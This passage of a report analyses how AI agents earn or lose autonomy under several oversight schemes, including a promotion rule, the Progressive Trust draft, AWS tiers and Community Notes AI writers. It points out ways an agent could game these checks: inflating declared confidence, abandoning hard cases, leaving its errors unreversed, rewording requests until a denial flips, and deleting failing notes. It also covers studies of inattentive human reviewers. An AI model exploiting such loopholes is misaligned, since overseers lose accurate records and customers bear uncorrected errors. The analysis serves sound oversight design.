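The system demotes the agent without human approval when the agent's correction rate exceeds a separate limit or when incoming cases look too unfamiliar. To regain the level, the agent must meet the full promotion rule again and get a new approval. Making demotion easier than promotion seems sensible, because a mistaken promotion could lead to wrong payments, which are a more serious problem than the extra reviewing time a mistaken demotion requires.

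However, the correction rate is a weaker warning sign at the autonomous level because people review fewer outputs. If the handler reads one claim in ten and the system counts the unread ones as needing no correction, an error rate of 20% will appear as 2%. Weber and Taneja also monitor quality scores for drift, so detecting a decline would depend largely on how well those scores reflect errors in claims that nobody has read.

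### A perfect record that never earns promotion

The requirement to improve has an odd consequence. Here are three agents after four windows of 50 outputs:

| Agent | Corrections per window | Total | Has its rate fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts badly and improves | 12, 9, 6, 3 | 30 | Yes |
| Good throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | No |
| Perfect throughout | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No |

Only the agent with the most corrections can move up. A perfect agent will never qualify, however long it works, because its correction rate is already zero and can't fall.

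The condition also adds less protection than it appears to. If an agent was above the threshold three windows ago and is at or below it now, its rate has fallen, so among agents that meet the threshold, the condition excludes only those that already met it three windows earlier. Some of them may deserve a closer look, such as an agent whose rate has risen from 2% to 8% under a threshold of 10%, but most of the others have longer good records.

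Correction rates fluctuate, so a good agent might pass by luck. If each output has a constant 6% chance of needing correction, the latest window will have fewer corrections than the one three windows earlier about 41% of the time. For an agent with a 1% chance, that happens only 27% of the time, so better agents would tend to wait longer.

An agent can also become ineligible for promotion if its manager takes too long to approve it. Suppose the agent that started badly continues to need three corrections per window. It meets the condition in windows four, five and six, when the comparison is with 12, 9 and 6 corrections. In window seven the comparison is with 3, so the agent no longer meets the condition, although its work has not become any worse.

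A supplier could exploit the rule by installing a weak model and replacing it with a better one a few weeks later. The same effect helps an agent that has just lost a level, because the window of poor results that caused the demotion makes the next improvement easier to show.

A possible fix, which is this report's suggestion and not the framework's, is to drop the comparison and require a correction rate at or below the threshold in each of the last three windows. With a threshold of 10%, the perfect agent would qualify after 150 outputs. The agent that started badly would need two more good windows after its fourth, so it would qualify after 300 outputs.

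This version also separates good agents from bad ones more reliably. At any one check, an agent with a constant 15% correction rate would have about a 19% chance of passing the two correction-rate conditions under the original rule, but about a 1% chance under the repaired one. For an agent with a constant 5% rate, the chance rises from 41% to 89%. These figures assume that outputs are independent and the reviewer's standards stay the same.

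### Errors that the reviewer misses

Weber and Taneja's main worry is that few corrections may mean an inattentive reviewer. If the reviewer never corrects a good output, then

measured correction rate = true error rate × share of errors caught.

Suppose 10% of the agent's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 30% of those. The measured error rate is 0.10 × 0.30 = 3%, so the agent would meet a 5% threshold even though its actual error rate is 10%.

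A reviewer who becomes less attentive can make an agent appear to improve when it hasn't. If the agent's error rate stays at 10% while the reviewer catches 90%, then 70%, 50% and finally 30% of the errors, the measured correction rate falls from 9% to 3%, and the agent would meet both correction-rate conditions. My suggested fix would only delay the problem, since a reviewer who stays inattentive for three windows would still let the agent pass.

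Missed errors also affect what the agent learns. The framework stores human decisions as examples that guide later outputs, and may eventually use them to retrain the model. Human acceptances and corrections each have a weight of 1.0, whereas the pilot gave automated comparisons between outputs a weight of 0.35. If the handler approves a wrong payment without reading it, the framework treats the approval as strong evidence that the payment was right.

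Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how this could become a feedback loop. A tired reviewer quickly approves fluent, confident summaries, and training on those approvals makes the agent produce more such summaries, which makes it even easier for the reviewer to approve without thinking. This can happen without the developers intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk and do not measure how often it occurs.

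The quality score is the only measure in the promotion rule that does not depend directly on the reviewer's attention. An accurate AI judge could block the promotion of an agent whose human reviewer has stopped reading its outputs. But the rule omits this check when an organisation has no validated scorer, which is when the reviewer matters most.

### How oversight changes with use

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study of Claude Code users that The Decoder reported on, found that new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

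Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed a default setting that requires manual approval. The interruption rate also does not measure what share of errors people caught, because nobody counted the ones they missed.

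Fewer interventions can accompany better work. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Correction rates should be read alongside a second measure like this success rate, although this one is not an independent check because Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

Claude also does more work between human decisions when the user is an expert. In the sessions that Anthropic rated for task expertise, an expert's prompt typically led to about 12 actions by Claude and a novice's to about five. Across all sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A correction rate based on finished outputs may therefore leave out poor choices made along the way, even when the reviewer is an expert.

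Experiments with known errors can measure attention more directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

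The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also used the results to support a product change. An automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands now replaces most manual approvals by default. Still, ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

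People may look more carefully at a draft than at a permission request. For example, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The Digital Apprentice's reviewers would be checking whole outputs, so the 13.6% figure may be too pessimistic for them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment that is closer to their task. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code passed the basic checks but contained a hidden defect, and the participants knew that the checks did not cover everything. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking reviewers whether they are still paying attention would therefore be a poor safeguard.

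Participants seemed to become less attentive soon after the agent succeeded. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These groups had only 12 and six people. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, although the gap in fix rates remained after the researchers adjusted for this. If the pattern holds more widely, an agent's remaining errors will become harder to catch as it improves, because reviewers will see fewer failures.

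Frequent use of AI agents did not make participants better at finding the defects, but skill in Python programming apparently did. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, while beginners fixed 17%. An organisation choosing reviewers for an apprentice should probably look for people who know the work well, even if they have little experience with agents.

### Planting errors to test the reviewer

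An organisation can measure a reviewer's attention by inserting wrong outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches. Weber and Taneja recommend "periodic seeded checks" of this kind but do not work out a procedure.

Suppose the insurer plants 40 wrong decisions among the agent's luggage claims and the handler catches 12, or 30%. If the handler corrects 3% of the agent's real outputs, the estimated true error rate is 0.03/0.30 = 10%. The insurer must leave the planted errors out of the agent's own record and make sure none of them leads to a payment.

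With only forty planted errors, the 95% interval for the handler's catch rate runs from about 17% to 47%. The agent's true error rate could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, even if the 3% figure were exact.

Airports have used the method for years. Their X-ray systems project images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners over four years. Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure attention to real ones.

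About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Their formula for how reliability grows with the number of images is

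new reliability = k × r/(1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the old reliability and k is how many times as many images the screener sees. Starting from 0.7 with 100 images, a screener would need about 170 for 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9.

An insurer would need a long time to test a handler on 100 planted errors. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the handler would have to review about 3,400 outputs, or 69 windows of 50. The insurer could plant errors more often, but that might change the behaviour it is trying to measure.

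People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. Taking the majority vote of seven students increased the share missed, because voting adds to the errors when each person is more likely to be wrong than right. So adding inattentive reviewers would not necessarily solve the apprentice's problem.

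Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. Participants received feedback on some images with known answers, mixed in with unlabelled ones. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous cells among the feedback images from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

Planted errors with immediate feedback might likewise make the handler more alert, which would be useful in itself. But the catch rate measured with planted errors may not apply once the insurer stops planting them. More false alarms would also count against the agent. If the handler wrongly "corrects" 5% of good outputs, even a perfect agent will have a correction rate of 5%.

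The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones. If they are easier to spot, the insurer will overestimate the handler's attention and underestimate the agent's error rate. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. Some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A handler under that pressure might learn to recognise the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

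Review time is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But finding and fixing a defect itself takes time, and a handler could leave a claim open without reading it.

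### The pilot

Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per arm and an open collection of material about one professional's methods. One AI model wrote the answers and another scored them on six qualities, including fit with the professional's method, use of approved sources and practical usefulness. The reported score, from 0 to 1, is the average of the six.

| How the system produced answers | Mean score |
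|---|---|
| Plain retrieval from the collection | 0.717 |
| Several candidate answers, keeping the best-scoring one | 0.780 |
| Combining different candidate answers | 0.803 |
| After onboarding, with a structured guide to the professional's methods | 0.957 |

Onboarding made by far the largest difference. However, some of the six qualities measure how closely an answer resembles the professional's own work, so giving the system a guide to that work should raise the score almost automatically. The scores come from before any human review, so they don't show whether the professional would have found the answers better. Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and present the pilot as an illustration of the mechanism.

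They also moved the prompts to a new topic. The mean score fell only to 0.930, but the score for practical usefulness was 0.770. Switching to a method that combined several answers restored the mean to 0.957 and raised practical usefulness to 0.905. Tracking each quality separately can help, since the mean alone would have hidden most of this problem.

The pilot did not test the promotion rule. Its results include no correction rates over successive windows and no promotions or demotions, and nobody planted errors to check the reviewer. A proper test would need both agents that start well and agents that start badly, and independent experts to grade their work before and after promotion.

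## Progressive Trust: a draft standard for scoring agents

Progressive Trust computes five scores from a log of an AI agent's actions and uses them to recommend more or less authority. Tom Sato of the Japanese company MyAuberge published the first version in May 2026 and version 03 in September. In *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, Sato (2026) compares the agent to a new employee, who starts with little authority and gains more by showing good judgement. The agent's record comes mostly from events that software records automatically, whereas in the Digital Apprentice it comes mainly from one professional's corrections.

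The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Sato intends it to become a standard, but the IETF's status page for version 02 lists it as an individual draft that no IETF group had adopted. Version 03 expires in March 2027. The draft's example figures are illustrative, and Sato reports no trial with real agents.

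Sato also writes that no standards body has an equivalent specification. That is debatable because the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) had already presented an open specification for governing AI agents in February. *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams, describes that framework as having promotion gates and automatic demotion.

### A log that the agent cannot edit

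In Sato's system, an enforcement component stands between the agent and whatever it works on. To pay a claim, for example, the insurer's agent submits a request with its credential, its reasons and its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action is correct. A policy engine then permits the action, denies it or sends it to a human. The enforcement component logs the request and the result and signs the entry with a private key.

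This makes tampering detectable, because an altered entry no longer matches its signature. Sato requires the scores to come only from signed entries, so an agent can't raise them by claiming success. Sessions that someone cuts short also count, because otherwise an agent could provoke a shutdown to escape a bad result.

The protection depends on keeping the key secret. Sato (2026) acknowledges in *Kernel Identity and Attestation for Governing Enforcement Components* that anyone who extracts the key can forge any entry. Special hardware can keep the key from leaving the device, but operators without that hardware may store the key in software if they disclose this.

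### Five scores and a weighted average

Each score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at a recommended baseline of 0.5. The weights and half-lives below are defaults that operators can change.

| Score | What raises it | What lowers it | Weight | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Confident requests that the policy engine permits | Confident requests that it denies | 0.30 | 60 days |
| Judgement | Asking for human help when a case needs it | Trivial requests, or urgent ones that nobody answers | 0.25 | 45 days |
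| Effectiveness | Sessions that reach their goal | Sessions that run out of time or break policy | 0.20 | 30 days |
| Precision | Few reversals | Actions that the agent later has to undo | 0.15 | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Revised requests that succeed after a denial | Repeating a denied request unchanged | 0.10 | 45 days |

Only precision has a complete formula:

precision = 1 − min(1, reversal rate/0.05).

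Suppose the insurer's agent takes 500 actions and later reverses 10 of them. Its reversal rate is 2%, so its precision is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. At a reversal rate of 5% or more, precision is zero. The 5% threshold is another default. With a 10% threshold, the same agent would score 0.8. Sato's own example gives an agent with one reversal in 47 actions a precision of 0.90, but the formula gives 0.57.

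For self-assessment and judgement, Sato labels events "strongly positive" or "mildly negative" without giving these labels numerical values, so two insurers could compute different scores from the same log.

If the agent scores 0.8 for self-assessment, 0.8 for judgement, 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.6 for precision and 0.9 for adaptability, its weighted average is

0.30 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.80.

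If it reversed 5% of its actions instead of 2%, the average would still be 0.71. An average can hide a serious weakness, and Sato forbids changing authority automatically based on the average alone.

### Conditions for promotion

The agent's credential carries a level from 1 to 3, which caps the authority that the credential can grant. The system recommends raising it by one when:

- all five scores meet the thresholds that the operator has set for the current level,
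- every score rests on at least 20 sessions,
- no score is declining, by default over the last 10 sessions, and
- no strongly negative event has occurred in the last 30 days.

A human must then approve the promotion and issue a new credential. Operators can't switch this requirement off.

Twenty sessions are weak evidence. Even if an agent succeeds in all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%. Promotion doesn't require a perfect record. If the operator sets the effectiveness threshold at 0.85, an agent could fail three of 20 equally weighted sessions and still qualify, and the upper bound would then be 34%.

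The judgement score can rest on even less evidence. In Sato's example, a human promotes an agent after 30 sessions in which it asked for help three times. Three good requests out of three are compatible with a long-run rate of bad requests as high as 63%. A minimum number of requests would address this better than a minimum number of sessions.

Human approval also covers less than it seems to, because policies can refer to the scores directly and so give an agent more authority without a promotion. In Sato's example, an agent may read health data once its self-assessment score reaches 0.75 and its judgement score 0.70. The agent's credential must already allow such access in principle, but nobody has to approve it when the scores reach those thresholds. Operators can also write policies that require fewer confirmations as the scores rise.

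The system recommends demoting an agent when its score falls below a threshold or after a single strongly negative event, such as a serious policy violation. Operators may automate only the least urgent demotions, so the more urgent ones always need human approval. For example, if an agent makes an urgent request for help and nobody answers, the system closes the session and urgently recommends demotion. The agent then keeps its level until a human responds, even though the problem arose because no human was available.

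### Decay, and scores that recover by waiting

A score moves back towards the baseline when the agent produces no new evidence for it. If the distance halves once per half-life, then after t days

score = 0.5 + (old score − 0.5) × 0.5^(t/half-life).

An effectiveness score of 0.9 with a half-life of 30 days falls to 0.7 after 30 idle days and to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.6 after 60. Sato requires only that at least half of the distance to 0.5 disappear within one half-life, so other curves are possible. In the draft's example, an effectiveness score of 0.87 falls to 0.685 after 45 days, whereas the formula above gives 0.63.

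Decay keeps an agent from relying forever on old successes, but it lowers only the agent's score, not its level. A high score never decays below 0.5, so idleness alone can't push it below a demotion threshold of 0.5 or lower. If the threshold were higher, every new agent would start below it. Operators can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for averages that decay has lowered, but Sato gives no default value for it. In the example, the agent still has its promotion after 45 idle days.

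The rules for low scores contradict each other. One clause forbids a score from rising without new evidence, but another moves scores below the baseline up towards it. If an agent with a precision of 0 does no further work, the second clause raises its precision to 0.25 after 30 days and to 0.375 after 60, which the first clause forbids.

Each clause has some merit. Evidence of bad work goes out of date, since somebody may have fixed the fault, and an agent that receives no work can't prove that it has improved. But waiting isn't evidence of improvement. If low scores recover by themselves, an agent with a precision of 0.2 needs only about 48 idle days to reach 0.4. A safer rule would leave the low score unchanged and let the agent raise it through work that a human approves in advance.

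### Permission and good outcomes

The self-assessment score compares the agent's confidence with the policy engine's decision, not with the action's outcome. Suppose the insurer's policy permits any payment under €1,000. If the agent is 95% confident about paying €900 on a fraudulent claim, it receives a strongly positive signal because the engine permits the payment.

Agents can also learn much of the answer in advance. In *The Agent Execution Protocol (AEP) for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), Sato explains that an agent can query the enforcement component for a list of the actions it currently permits. An agent that checks the list and then declares high confidence may get an excellent score without knowing anything about insurance.

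The signals may even reward exaggeration. A permitted request earns a strongly positive signal if the declared confidence was at least 0.80, a positive one from 0.60 to 0.79, and a neutral one below that. Denials use the same thresholds, with negative signals in place of positive ones. Suppose strong signals count as 2 points and ordinary ones as 1. An agent that estimates a 55% chance of permission and reports 0.55 earns nothing. If it reports 0.80, its expected score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.2 points. Elsewhere, Sato describes a perfect score as one where declared confidence matches the rate of permission. An operator who scored agents that way could remove the incentive to exaggerate.

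### Scoring requests for help

The judgement score depends on how the human responds to the agent's request. If the human stops the session, the signal is strongly positive, since the agent presumably asked before doing harm. If the human redirects the agent or approves after some thought, the signal is positive. If the human approves within 30 seconds, the request counts as trivial and the signal is mildly negative.

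The 30-second rule should discourage agents from flooding people with pointless questions, but it uses the reviewer's speed to measure a question's difficulty. If an inattentive reviewer approves a doubtful €50,000 payment in ten seconds, the agent's score falls even though it was right to ask. An agent also gains points for a trivial request if the reviewer opens it and goes to lunch before answering.

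An urgent request that nobody answers gives the agent a strongly negative signal, which blocks promotion for 30 days. An agent that fails to ask gets only a mildly negative signal, and only if it has repeatedly declared uncertainty. Once promoted, an agent may therefore put its level at greater risk by asking for help than by keeping quiet. An agent could also earn strongly positive signals by proposing obviously bad payments and asking a human about them. The 30-second rule wouldn't catch this, because it applies only to approvals. The agent would lose some credit for effectiveness, because a session that a human stops counts mildly against it.

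### Easy sessions and errors left standing

A secure log prevents forged entries, but an agent can still improve its record by handling mostly easy sessions. Suppose that, out of 100 claims, an agent can settle all 60 easy ones and half of the other 40. It would reach its goal in 80% of sessions if it handled every claim, and in 100% if it handled only the easy ones, with no difference in skill. Even if the agent doesn't choose its claims, an operator who wants it promoted could send it the easy ones.

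An agent may also be able to protect its score by abandoning difficult claims, because Sato treats a session that the agent closes itself as neutral for effectiveness. If the calculation leaves out neutral sessions, the agent could close all 40 hard claims and have a perfect score. Sato gives longer sessions more weight, which helps if hard claims take more steps but also rewards an agent for taking unnecessary steps.

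Even reaching the goal is weak evidence of quality. In the execution protocol, a case reaches its goal when it enters a particular state, such as "settled", and a claim can be settled with the wrong amount paid.

Progressive Trust calculates precision by counting reversals rather than errors. Suppose two agents each make five wrong payments in 100 actions. If one notices and reverses all five, its precision is 0, while the other, which notices none, has a precision of 1. Humans may exempt reversals that outside events made necessary, but not an agent's corrections of its own mistakes. This seems to be the most harmful incentive in the draft, because it rewards an agent for leaving customers with the consequences of its errors.

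Adaptability has a milder version of the problem. After a denial, the component lists which parts of the agent's stated reasoning would have to change for the request to succeed. The agent must declare what it has changed before it tries again. The component checks that this declaration is specific, but not that it is true. An agent could raise its score by rewording its reasons until the engine permits the same payment, while one that accepts the denial and stops gets a neutral signal.

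Sato recognises that a high score may mean little in unfamiliar work, and recommends, but does not require, separate records for different types of task. By default, the agent's scores combine sessions of every type, so 200 luggage claims could help it qualify for more authority over medical claims.

### A new model behind the same name

The scores belong to the agent's registered identity. The draft's security section covers threats such as falsified scores and manipulated decay settings, but not what happens when someone replaces the language model behind that identity. The execution protocol treats the choice of model as "opaque to the protocol". Sato's *Kernel Identity and Attestation* lists, as a high-priority open question, whether an agent should have to prove that it runs an approved model.

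Under the current drafts, the insurer could replace the model and the new one would inherit all five scores. If the insurer kept the old model but gave it a new identity, its record would start over.

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* is stricter, recommending that a significant change of model or version reopen the decision about an agent's authority, because the agent earned that authority under the old model. This seems right even when the new model is better on average, since it may still fail on claims that the old one handled well. Sato's reasoning about decay also supports this. Sato gives self-assessment the longest half-life on the grounds that it is a stable property of the agent's design, and a new model changes the design.

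But erasing the whole record would also be a mistake. Part of the agent's success may come from its instructions, its tools and the limits on what it can do, which may all stay the same. Frequent resets would also keep the record short. If the agent handles 100 claims a month and its supplier changes the model every month, even a perfect record could never rule out a failure rate of 3%. The insurer might then put off useful updates, including security fixes, to preserve its agent's level.

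One compromise is to give old sessions less weight. If 300 clean sessions under the old model counted as 150, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 2% instead of 1%. But the old record can't show whether half is the right weight.

It may be better to keep the log and use it to test the new model. Suppose the insurer has 300 old claims for which auditors have established the correct decision. It can run the new model on them without letting it pay anyone, and count the errors. If the new model gets 15 wrong, its error rate on these claims is 5%, however good the old model's record was. The test is less informative if the supplier trained the new model on the same claims. It also works poorly for long sessions, because the new model may ask questions that the old one never asked, and the log doesn't contain the customer's answers to them.

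While the test is running, a human could approve each of the agent's actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* recommends that every grant of authority have an end date, after which the agent needs the same approval for each action until the responsible person renews the grant based on the agent's recent record. These end dates would give some protection even if the supplier changed the model without telling anyone.

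### Amazon's graduated autonomy

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, describes a similar system for its customers in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. Every agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, and a score from 0 to 100 determines its tier after that.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
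| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, while the system flags anomalies for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with an audit afterwards |

The score covers the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. Accuracy means completing tasks with the expected outcomes, which is closer to what the insurer cares about than whether a policy engine permitted an action. AWS also plants test cases with known correct behaviour among the agent's real work. When humans reject the agent's proposals, they lower the maximum safety score it can get, so if they reject 30%, safety can't exceed 70.

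Demotion is immediate when safety falls below a separate minimum, so good results elsewhere can't compensate for dangerous behaviour. Promotion is slower because the score must stay above the promotion threshold for the whole 50-action window, and that threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier. The gap prevents an agent near a boundary from moving up and down repeatedly. AWS does not mention human approval for promotions, which Sato insists on, or any decay for idle agents.

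When someone changes the agent's instructions, configuration or tools, the new version must pass a set of tests before release, and a single unauthorised tool call in a simulated attack fails it. AWS notes that a model update can also change an agent's behaviour, but doesn't list model updates among the changes that trigger these tests. It also gives no rule for resetting the tier when a new version passes.

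AWS sets a minimum score only for safety, so an agent can make up for poor accuracy with its other scores. If accuracy is the percentage of tasks completed correctly and the other four scores are perfect, an agent needs an accuracy of 84% to reach the 96 points required to enter the autonomous tier (0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96). To stay there it needs only 91 points, or an accuracy of 64%. An agent that gets more than a third of its tasks wrong could therefore keep full access. Sato's rule that every score must meet its own threshold would prevent such an agent's promotion if one of the scores measured accuracy.

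## Community Notes: people and AI systems that earn the right to write

The social network X, formerly Twitter, runs a fact-checking system called Community Notes in which people and AI systems gain powers through their records. Volunteers called contributors write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the ratings are good enough, X shows the note to everyone under the post. The system started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, and AI systems have written notes for it since September 2025.

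A writer only proposes a note, so the authority lies with the raters. Their decisions can affect how widely a post spreads. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are describing their own system.

### How people earn the right to write

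People can join Community Notes if they have been active on X for six months, have a verified phone number and have followed the platform's rules, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. At first they can only rate notes. Their rating score starts at zero, rises when a rating matches the status the note eventually gets, and falls when it doesn't. Once it reaches five, they can write notes. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* adds that contributors who repeatedly write unhelpful notes lose points and may temporarily lose the right to write.

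Rating notes shows newcomers what other people find helpful. Those who rate well may still write bad notes, but the lock limits the damage.

A contributor's record also determines whether their ratings count fully. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, from an older version of X's guide, gives each rater a score of

(s − 10 × h)/t,

where t is the number of their early ratings on notes that later received a verdict, s is how many of those matched the verdict, and h is the number of extremely abusive notes they rated helpful. "Early" means within 48 hours and before the note's first verdict, so nobody can improve their score by copying known answers. X ignores a rater's ratings in the second round of scoring if the score is below 0.66.

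Suppose Priya has made 30 early ratings and 21 matched the verdict. Her score is 0.70, so her ratings count. If she had also rated one abusive note helpful, her score would be 0.37 and her ratings would not count. But the rule requires only ten ratings, and only one of them has to be on a note that received a verdict, so a newcomer gets a perfect score if that one rating matched.

### How X decides which notes to show

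If X counted votes, whichever political side had more raters could decide every dispute. It uses a "bridging" algorithm instead, which looks for notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A helpful rating counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The general term μ measures how favourably people rate notes overall, the rater term i_u how generous this rater is, and the note term i_n how well this note does with raters of every viewpoint. The last term measures how well the rater's viewpoint f_u matches the note's viewpoint f_n. It is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

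The software sets all these numbers together so that its predictions come close to the actual ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from who has tended to disagree with whom, without being given their politics. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that the inferred viewpoints line up closely with left and right. X shows a note only if i_n is high enough. The basic threshold in X's guide has been 0.40.

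Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for everyone, and let f_u be −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Everyone on the left finds note A helpful and nobody on the right does, so the best fit satisfies

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0.

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2 × i_n = 1, so i_n = 0.2. The note's viewpoint f_n is −0.5, which accounts for the whole difference between the two sides. Three-quarters of each side find note B helpful, so f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

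| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the left | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Helpful ratings from the right | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 80% | 75% |
| Note term i_n | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Shown? | No | Yes |

Note A has more supporters but fails. Another thousand left-leaning supporters wouldn't help, because the average on the left is already 1.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every note term towards zero. Li and Bakker explain that the penalty stays the same size however many ratings a note has, so it affects notes with few ratings most. If it worked like five extra ratings at the 0.3 baseline, note B would score 0.43 with 100 ratings but only 0.30 with ten ratings in the same proportions. Many good notes may therefore fail because too few people rate them. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that X never shows a note on 91% of the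 posts where someone has proposed one.

### Admitting AI writers

Li and colleagues proposed in June 2025 that AI systems write notes alongside people, but that only people rate the notes. Their paper makes an argument and sets out a research agenda but reports no experiment. X announced on 1 July that AI note writers could "earn the ability to propose Community Notes", as The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported.

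In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which De, Slaughter and colleagues analyse in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). When a contributor with a strong writing record flags a post, X's language model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to people's ratings and suggestions. But AI systems still can't rate notes, and in September 2026 Miller and colleagues described contributors' ratings as the only way for a note to be shown.

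AI writers therefore can't earn admission by rating, as people do. They submit test notes instead, and software checks the latest 50:

- at least 95% must have working links,
- at least 98% must pass a check for harassment and abuse, and
- a model that predicts whether people will find a note helpful must give enough of them good scores and not too many of them very bad ones.

This test seems fairly easy. Of 65 AI accounts that started it, 13 never submitted 50 notes. Only five of the other 52 failed the quality checks.

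### Limits that follow the record

After admission, human verdicts determine how much an AI writer may submit. X calculates its hit rate, which is the number of notes shown minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. (The two-week version of the rate leaves out notes with fewer than ten ratings and no verdict.)

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
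| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Human notes that get at least ten ratings or a verdict are shown 10.4% of the time and rated not helpful 9.0% of the time. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4%, the difference between the two, and could submit five notes a day.

A good record also gives a writer more posts to choose from. Every writer can use a feed of posts flagged by many users, which has about 430 posts a day. The largest feed has about 24,000 posts a day and is open only to writers whose helpful verdicts outnumber their unhelpful ones by at least 100 over the last 90 days.

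A writer's limit falls to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts are unhelpful, and to two if eight of its last ten are. Five verdicts are not much evidence. A writer that gets unhelpful verdicts 10% of the time would get three or more in a given run of five only about 1% of the time, but a writer with a 30% rate, close to the human average, would get three or more 16% of the time.

AI writers can protect their hit rate by deleting notes that are doing badly. Suppose a writer submits 100 notes, of which raters approve 15 and are about to reject ten. Its hit rate would be 5%, which would limit it to 15 notes a day. If it deletes eight of the ten before the verdict, they still count among the 100 notes but not as rejections. Its hit rate is then 13%, and its limit is 140 notes a day.

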